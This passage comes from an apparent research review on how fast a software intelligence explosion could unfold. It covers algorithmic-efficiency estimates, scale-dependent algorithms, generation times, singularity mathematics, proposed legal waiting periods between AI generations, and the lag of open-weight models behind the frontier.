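The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each of several levels of ability. Because there are so few models at each level, this method can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

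Ho's 2024 study also assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and allowed for differences between developers. They found that methods shared across the field still raised effective compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

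The newest figure, from October 2026, is 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli pooled four estimates to get it, giving most weight to the compute needed to *run* a model at a fixed level of performance, which is different from training efficiency.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | The main training run, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly the main training run | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
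| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field | 3.5-fold | Not given |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Matching an ability that another model already has | 60-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running a model | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Some of these ranges are 80% intervals and others are 95%, so their widths aren't strictly comparable. But nearly all the evidence points to a gain of at least severalfold a year for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, two- to sixfold, though it relies on a 2024 study.

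Ho finds his own guess of a tenfold yearly efficiency gain hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Better data could explain part of this, especially when a small model learns from a larger model's output. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, so the larger model's contribution looks like better software. The other likely explanation is that some algorithms help more as training runs get larger.

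### Removing one improvement at a time

At the rate in the 2024 study, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They trained a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

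Most components made less than a twofold difference, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. The total was still below 100-fold after adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time.

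Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent algorithm, one whose advantage over older methods grows with training compute. But the gap between a modern transformer and one built from older components stayed nearly constant as compute grew.

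The second scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between data and model size. The 2020 Kaplan scaling rule put too much of any extra compute into larger networks instead of more text. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increased model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well for small models, but the Kaplan rule wastes more compute as models grow.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to runs of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a size based on the trend for notable models in 2023 rather than on the very largest runs. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the better balance gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these make a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly four fifths of the 22,000-fold gain, and the first two improvements account for 88% of the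 part they could reconstruct. For runs of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain they would expect from better hardware.

These results mean that a steady measured rate of algorithmic progress can come from larger training runs rather than new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in training models, gives an example. Suppose the field switched to transformers in 2018 and never improved its algorithms again. If larger runs made the transformer's advantage over LSTMs ten times greater by 2025, the usual method would record a further tenfold gain, or 39% a year. The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one kind of transformer, trained on ever more compute, would gain about 63% a year relative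 to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary transformers.

The 352-fold figure is weakly supported. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the figure depends on extrapolating to runs about 100,000 times larger, and a small error in the slope of the trend would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The claim that transformers gain more from scale is much better supported, since earlier work on speech found the same.

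It is less clear whether newer algorithms are also scale-dependent. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Estimated time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as expected if their algorithms differ in efficiency by the same factor at every scale. But both families date from 2024, and the study by Gundlach and colleagues stops in 2023, so neither study covers the reasoning models that followed.

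### Algorithms that wait for more compute

The usual model of AI progress assumes that ability equals A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling either one then doubles ability, measured in arbitrary units. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

ability = min(A, T) × T.

Here min(A, T) means whichever is smaller, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

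| A | T | Ability if it equals A × T | Ability if it equals min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability in both models. Raising A to 1,000 then increases ability another tenfold in the usual model but adds nothing in the alternative. But if the company later trains with ten times as much compute, ability in the alternative model rises a hundredfold, because the better algorithms then have enough compute to work with.

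The alternative could easily mislead someone measuring progress. When A is larger than T, ability equals T × T, so the usual method of dividing ability by training compute leaves T. If training compute grew fivefold a year, algorithms would seem to improve fivefold a year even if nobody discovered anything. This apparent progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. A forecaster who attributed it all to research effort would overestimate r.

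Real algorithms are not this extreme. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, whereas in the min(A, T) model it could make an algorithm ten times as useful. A software explosion would also start when very large training runs were already possible, so a new method as good as the transformer could immediately provide its full advantage at that scale. But old methods would stop gaining from larger runs, so progress would depend on finding new methods, and Gundlach and colleagues found only two large scale-dependent improvements in the 11 years they studied.

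Such methods may be hard to find without large experiments, because they can look unremarkable or even harmful at small scale. Much research on model design is also mainly meant to make larger training runs possible. The Dwarkesh Podcast article points out that many design changes keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as models grow. Further work of this kind would be less useful if the number of chips were fixed.

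Compute's importance is clearest in the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to training compute, and warn that progress may slow significantly if growth in compute slows. But they assume that algorithms help models of every size by the same factor, so their formula can't be used to determine how much of compute's contribution depended on using the transformer architecture.

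Whitfill and colleagues estimated how long a slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress. In their model, algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete). OpenAI's spending projections implied that compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Time horizons have grown faster since they made this forecast, so the four-year delay is more informative than the dates. The model assumes that a software explosion can't happen, so it isn't evidence against one.

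In the Epoch AI review, Ho weighs two corrections to earlier estimates of r. Faster software progress makes an explosion more likely, but he thinks dependence on training compute lowers the odds enough that, on balance, an explosion is less likely than he previously believed. He gives roughly a 15% chance that software efficiency would increase 100,000-fold within a year if AI automates AI research. This is near the low end of Tom Davidson's estimate of 10% to 40% for a gain of that size despite compute bottlenecks.

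### Could researchers find methods that need less compute?

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past improvements favoured large runs. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that made the best use of a fixed amount. They also couldn't test methods that needed far more compute than they had. If chips became scarce for a long time, or a company asked its AI researchers to improve models on fixed compute, the researchers might find methods that work well within those limits. Academics already do some of this because they can't afford large runs.

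An automated workforce could plausibly find methods that remove the need for large runs, but academic work is only weak evidence that it would. Researchers with small budgets have wanted such methods for years, and large runs are still needed. Ho suspects that very effective methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them. A large automated workforce might still succeed where a few academics have not.

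Some recent models match or beat older ones without using more training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests that efficiency has grown two- to fivefold a year. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a recent program called nanochat trains a model for $73 that matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Cheaper hardware explains perhaps a factor of six, according to the blog post on algorithmic progress. That would leave a factor of about 100 for better data, algorithms and code, or nearly twofold a year. All four models are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain these gains.

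Small models have improved quickly in other comparisons too. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. The most efficient of these models still used around 2,500 times as much compute as the largest runs in the Gundlach experiments, which used about 10^18 operations. Efficiency might therefore improve quickly at this intermediate scale even if it improved slowly in very small models.

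Matching an old model with less computing power is easier than building a better frontier model on the same chips. Later developers can train small models on the output of larger ones and copy methods that have already worked. Training on a larger model's output reduces the computing power needed for an existing ability, but by itself it doesn't produce a model better than the developer's best. A software explosion would require the best models to keep improving.

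Further training after the main run may improve AI without making the main run larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much from it as they would have from ten times more compute in the main run, though they cost much more to use. Ho also thinks AI improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. If so, better algorithms don't always need larger runs, but public data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

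Reasoning methods may work only when the starting model is large enough. Beren argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to find some correct answers by themselves, which gave the training something to reward. The same methods would probably have achieved little on GPT-2. This requirement is less of an obstacle to a software explosion, because frontier companies already have large enough models. It would matter more if each further gain in reasoning required a larger starting model.

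### Measuring efficiency at several scales

Researchers could test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale by training models with methods from different years at several fixed levels of compute, such as the best methods of 2022 and 2026 at 10^19, 10^21 and 10^23 operations. If the newer methods needed a tenth as much compute to reach the same ability at all three levels, the usual A × T model would be about right for those years. If their advantage grew with compute from threefold to tenfold to thirtyfold, a large part of the measured progress would depend on scale.

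Researchers would have to tune each method separately at each model size, because settings that suit a small model can make a large one perform poorly. They would also need to repeat the runs with old and new data, and count the compute used to produce any training examples that came from a larger model. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of better data or of the larger model for a better algorithm. They would need to compare training after the main run separately, and include the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer.

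Ho thinks the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were small largely because the team lacked compute. Frontier companies could afford larger experiments and may already have some of the results. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at multiple scales. Companies could publish these as ratios without describing the algorithms.

Comparing old methods can't show what researchers would invent if compute stopped growing. To test that, a company could give a team of AI researchers a fixed limit on the size of any training run and no access to larger models' outputs. If the team kept finding gains after the first easy ones, that would suggest research can adapt to scarce compute. The company would still have to check that the new methods worked in a frontier-sized run.

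## How quickly one generation of AI could follow another

A better algorithm doesn't speed up research until a company has built it into the AI that does the research. The time between one AI system and the successor that takes over its research work, called the generation time, therefore matters as much as the size of each improvement.

If each generation of AI takes three months and doubles AI's ability, ability grows 2^4 = 16-fold a year. After ten years it would be about a trillion times its starting level, but the growth rate would still be 16-fold a year.

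Now suppose each generation takes 76% as long as the last, the ratio Chan and colleagues' figures give for successive doublings of software. Infinitely many generations then fit into

3 ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 12.5 months.

The times for the first few generations are plausible enough, and the fifth takes a month. But the 10th takes about eight days, the 20th takes 12 hours, and the 30th takes 46 minutes. A company can't research, train and test a frontier model in 46 minutes, so the pattern must end well before the 30th generation.

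If no generation could take less than a month, the first five would take about nine months. After that, ability would double every month, or grow 2^12 = 4,096-fold a year. Progress would stop accelerating but would still be far faster than with three-month generations.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out what AI would need to reach infinite ability in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. He doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A singularity in a model means the model must fail before the singularity's date, although it may describe progress well until it fails.

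The growth model that Chan and colleagues use treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain speeds up research at once. In that model, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from the particular formula. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many colleagues it has. Then

dA/dt = k · A · log A.

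The growth rate of A keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes any exponential, but A stays finite at every date. This kind of growth is rare in continuous models because a slightly stronger or weaker effect would produce a different kind of growth.

When improvements arrive in steps, ability can grow faster than exponentially and still be finite at every date. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after a year, and three months later it exceeds three million. If the same rule applied continuously, ability would reach infinity after the first three months. With steps it stays finite, because only finitely many generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

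Ord proves that a singularity requires the total gain across generations to grow without limit and the generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since the same small gain in every generation is enough. Ord calls the second the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

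Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if the time each one takes shrinks fast enough. If the nth generation took 3/n months, a company would get through about 30 generations in the first year and more than 1,600 in the second, but the total would be finite after any number of years. If it took 3/n^1.01 months, infinitely many would fit into about 25 years. No real measurement could distinguish these two cases, and Ord warns that data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

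A falling doubling time can also mislead, because it does not always lead to a singularity, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If every generation takes three months but the gains grow from twofold to fourfold to eightfold, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 1. If that pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but ability is still finite at every date. Similarly, if ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite in a finite time.

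The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon could become infinite simply because AI stopped making mistakes on the kind of task METR uses. Such an AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. If each generation still improves ability by the same proportion, progress would accelerate while generations got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady rate once they reached the minimum, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. He stresses that this could still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

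### What has to happen in order

The main training run takes three months or more, and until recently such runs were getting longer. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expected them to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than nine months stop making economic sense.

A long run commits a company to the chips and methods it started with. Suppose the company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and each day of training becomes twice as effective for every d months it waits before starting. The best length for the run is then

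d ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44d.

If d is six months, the run should last nearly nine months. If progress speeds up so that d is one month, it should last about six weeks. Faster progress therefore gives companies a reason to shorten their training runs, as long as the better methods make up for the lost training time.

Some of the calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. Trammell points out that more chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. A company also couldn't skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because a network with 10 trillion adjustable values, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, a number with about three trillion digits.

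The research before a training run has a similar limit. Suppose it involves 10 weeks of experiments that must follow one another, plus 990 weeks of work that researchers can divide among themselves. It would take 20 weeks with 99 researchers, 11 weeks with 990, and just over 10 weeks with a million.

A company can raise this limit by finding better ways to divide the work. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project use more AI agents at once.

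To measure how many agents can usefully work on a problem at once, Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, to larger and larger groups of agents for the same length of time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then test how much that number rises with better coordination tools. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

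Preparing the training data may also take longer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI surpasses human experts, it will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. An AI that learns from the outcome of a six-month project also has to wait six months for that feedback, unless it can simulate the project.

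After training a model, a company has to test it, and people have to decide whether to trust it with the next round of research. The company could skip or shorten these steps, but it would then have less time to notice a dangerous fault before the model helped build its successor.

Companies can overlap some of this work, for example by continuing research while a model trains. A company could start a new three-month training run every month and get a new model every month. But each model would take three months to train before it could help with research, so each generation would take at least three months.

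### Shorter training, or none

Companies can use efficiency gains to train models faster instead of making them more capable. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this slows progress. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. Halving the whole generation time also requires halving the training time, which uses up a sixth doubling without making models more capable. Progress still accelerates, but each halving of the generation time takes about 20% longer than it would if training didn't have to speed up too.

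If one doubling were enough to speed up research, the extra doubling required by retraining would make acceleration take twice as long. Retraining therefore slows acceleration most in the most extreme scenarios.

These estimates assume that companies shorten training gradually as progress speeds up. If full automation came suddenly, while training still took months, the delay would be greater. Forethought simulated this case, assuming that half the compute was used to look for better algorithms and half to retrain the AI continuously. The table shows how many months the simulated AI took to reach infinite ability.

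| Doublings of software before research goes twice as fast | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The bottom row also assumes a faster starting pace. Forethought concluded that an explosion would probably take at least ten months unless companies had already shortened their training runs or could make large gains without retraining.

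Ord's argument implies that ability would never become infinite if generations had a minimum length, so the table is more useful for comparing delays than for predicting dates. Cutting a three-month training run to one hour on the same chips would use up about 11 doublings of training efficiency and require the company to shorten the chain of calculations that have to happen in order.

The main workaround is to keep improving the same base model. A company can train it further with reinforcement learning, give it better tools and instructions, or make it cheaper to run. Some of these rounds of improvement are very short. An agent might rewrite its own instructions in seconds and start using them immediately.

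Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Repeated reinforcement learning may have more room for improvement, since it changes the model itself. If most future progress could come this way, the main training run would no longer set the time between generations.

Outsiders can't easily tell how quickly one generation of AI already follows another. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.2 during 2026, but a version number doesn't show whether the company trained a new base model. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check.

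### How fast and how far?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress a software explosion would bring before it ended. They start at the moment a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software then takes

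2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here r is the returns to research effort, and p is how many times the pace doubles when the amount of AI labour working in parallel doubles. As software approaches its limits, r falls steadily to zero. Davidson and Houlden drew the inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
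| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and a 40% chance of that much in four months. For ten years of progress, they put the chances at 20% in one year and 10% in four months. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including gains from both chips and software. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

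With the median inputs, nearly all of the first year's progress comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. Software doubles every three months before automation, so the speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. Later doublings shorten only to about 10 days, then lengthen again once r drops below 1. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, the equivalent of 6.5 years of software progress, or a little over three years of total progress.

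Generation time still matters in this case. If the company could improve its AI researchers only once every three months, software would double about five times in the first three months instead of about eight, because ideas would get harder to find while the researchers stayed the same.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which companies shorten training as progress speeds up. This barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year, which stayed at 56–57%. They had already allowed for training time in the initial speed-up. A fixed minimum training time would probably make more difference, particularly in the fastest scenarios.

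The inputs depend heavily on judgment. Davidson and Houlden compared several methods of estimating the initial speed-up in software progress. Five surveyed researchers gave estimates that imply a tenfold speed-up when asked directly, and 28-fold when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic calculation gave 15-fold. It assumes that 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress 2.8-fold, while making them think 30 times faster would speed it up 5.5-fold, because faster thinking doesn't cause researchers to duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eightfold to be conservative.

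Their median for r is 1.2. They started with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They then added gains from later training and made several reductions, including for fixed chips and for returns that worsen over time. Without the doubling, r would be about 0.6, and progress would start to slow immediately after the initial jump.

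The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, which they estimate is about 10,000 times as many as a human education. Allowing for error, they think AI could improve by two to six factors of ten before it learns as efficiently as people do. They add another four to ten factors of ten for ways AI could surpass human learning, such as studying only relevant material and avoiding the physical constraints of the brain. Their separate guesses for these further gains add up to as many as 14 factors of ten, but they lowered the total because some of the gains might overlap.

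Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers. It could overestimate an explosion because weaker AI systems may find the easy improvements before full automation. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has already roughly doubled suggests that this may be happening. The model is conservative in assuming that companies stop adding chips.

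### What forecasters expected

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, who have very accurate records on general questions. They were asked whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean growth at at least three times the earlier pace. The median probability was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

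Davidson and Houlden's 60% is much higher partly because they assume that full automation has already happened. If there were a one-in-three chance of automation coming early enough, and a 60% chance of a tripled pace afterwards, the overall probability would be 20%, the same as the specialists' figure. This comparison is rough because METR's question counts growth in chips, but also requires the faster pace to last for two years, starting by January 2027.

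METR also asked the forecasters to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. The two groups disagreed more about what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the specialists thought a tripled pace more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

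The survey had only 18 participants, so it can't show what experts in general believe. Some participants seem to have interpreted the question differently. All 18 answered before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, so their forecasts may be out of date.

### A minimum set by law

Governments could set a minimum time between generations of AI even if the technology allowed a faster pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

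If training took three months and the wait between generations added two, each generation would take at least five months. If ability doubled each generation, the wait would cut yearly growth from 16-fold to about fivefold (2^(12/5)). As long as generations had a minimum length, there could be no singularity, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time, however much better each model was than the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the gains increased from one generation to the next.

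The wait might cause a much smaller delay in practice, because companies could keep doing research with their previous model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

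In the same model, postponing a main training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. If that is roughly right, a rule that delayed only the largest training runs would achieve little. A rule that required developers to wait before using any better model for research would also cover improvements from later training.

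Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even if all research stopped during each wait, the waits would add only 84 days over six generations. Gould and Bostock estimate that the waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

The rule would also need to define clearly what counts as a significantly more capable model. Otherwise a company could make many upgrades too small to trigger the wait and use each one for research immediately. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait would apply to every improvement.

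## What less dependence on huge data centres would change

AI companies use huge data centres to train models of a given ability, to stay ahead of competitors, and to run a large automated research workforce. Better software can quickly reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given ability. It does much less to reduce the number needed to stay ahead, because competitors' software improves too. A company with more chips can also still run more automated researchers, however few chips each one needs.

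### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, about the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 by Epoch AI's count. If efficiency then improves threefold a year and the gains hold at every scale, another developer could train an equally capable model in the same time on about 33,000 chips after one year and about 3,700 after three. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of improvement.

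| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67,000 | 44,000 | 30,000 |
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The threefold rate matches existing estimates for the main training run, and the tenfold rate matches those for all of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a rate of 1.5-fold a year for small models, and estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because some of the best algorithms help more in larger runs, a developer with only a few thousand chips might not get the full gain.

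Chips improve as well. Performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.6-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that rate, about 900 of the newest chips could do the work of the 3,700 older ones.

Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which may themselves have needed a huge data centre to train.

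### Waiting for chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That growth may be slowing. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will eventually slow to that rate.

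The chips also need buildings and electricity. Large AI data centres start operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction begins, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The fastest project was Colossus 2 in Memphis. Quartz (2026) reported that it was aiming to reach a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant, in 12 months.

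Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* puts the wait at four years or more, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of the wait by choosing a site that already has a connection, such as the Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's Stargate project is building. But Lordstown has banned future data centres, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* also notes local opposition to a site in Michigan.

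These delays affect takeoff speed only to the extent that progress needs new hardware. Suppose each generation of AI needs ten times the effective compute of the last. If computing power from chips grows 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, each generation takes about a year. Suppose automated researchers then make software progress ten times as fast. If software can provide the whole tenfold gain, the next generation takes about two and a half months.

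If half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3.2, has to come from more chips, the next generation still takes nearly a year, however good the researchers are. If growth in chips slowed to 2.5-fold a year, it would take 15 months. But if only a tenth of the gain had to come from chips, getting them would take little more than two months, and hardware would no longer be the main limit. AI could therefore progress very quickly while still using enormous data centres, as long as each improvement needed few additional chips.

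### Why leaders keep building

A company that can train last year's best model on a third of its chips will probably use all of them to train a better one. If its number of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and its training efficiency threefold, the effective compute of its largest runs rises about 970-fold in three years. By then a developer with 3,700 chips could match the company's original model, but that model would be far behind the frontier.

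The leaders are also gaining chips faster than everyone else. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The record capacity for a single site rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and Meta's planned Hyperion site would have the equivalent of 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

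In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by being more efficient. Many Chinese companies and developers of open models are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A new method closes the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one. If both become three times as efficient, the leader still has ten times the effective compute.

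The smaller company could try to invent better algorithms. Scarce compute pushes its researchers towards risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, whereas a leader has more to lose if a huge training run fails. But the leader can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

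The leaders' methods are easier to copy than their data centres. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it. But leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models. Even a company that immediately understood a competitor's method would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

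Ho thinks smaller companies gain most from distillation, which means training their models on the output of frontier models. He estimates, with low confidence, that this can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. Distillation works less well for very small models. When DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable values on output from its R1 model, the small model scored 29% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%. Leading companies could also keep their best models to themselves, leaving competitors nothing recent to learn from.

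Ho concludes that efficiency probably can't fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though a breakthrough might change this. Automated research could widen the gap, since a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally efficient AI researcher, and may also have a better model to run. Large data centres could then become more valuable to companies trying to lead the field, even as companies that only want to match an existing ability need ever fewer chips.

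### Testing this on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Many of these models come from companies with much less compute than the leaders, so how far they lag behind the leaders' models gives some idea of how far efficiency can make up for fewer chips.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score. Epoch AI has made similar comparisons with other tests.

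| Models compared with the frontier | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
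| Chinese models compared with American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |

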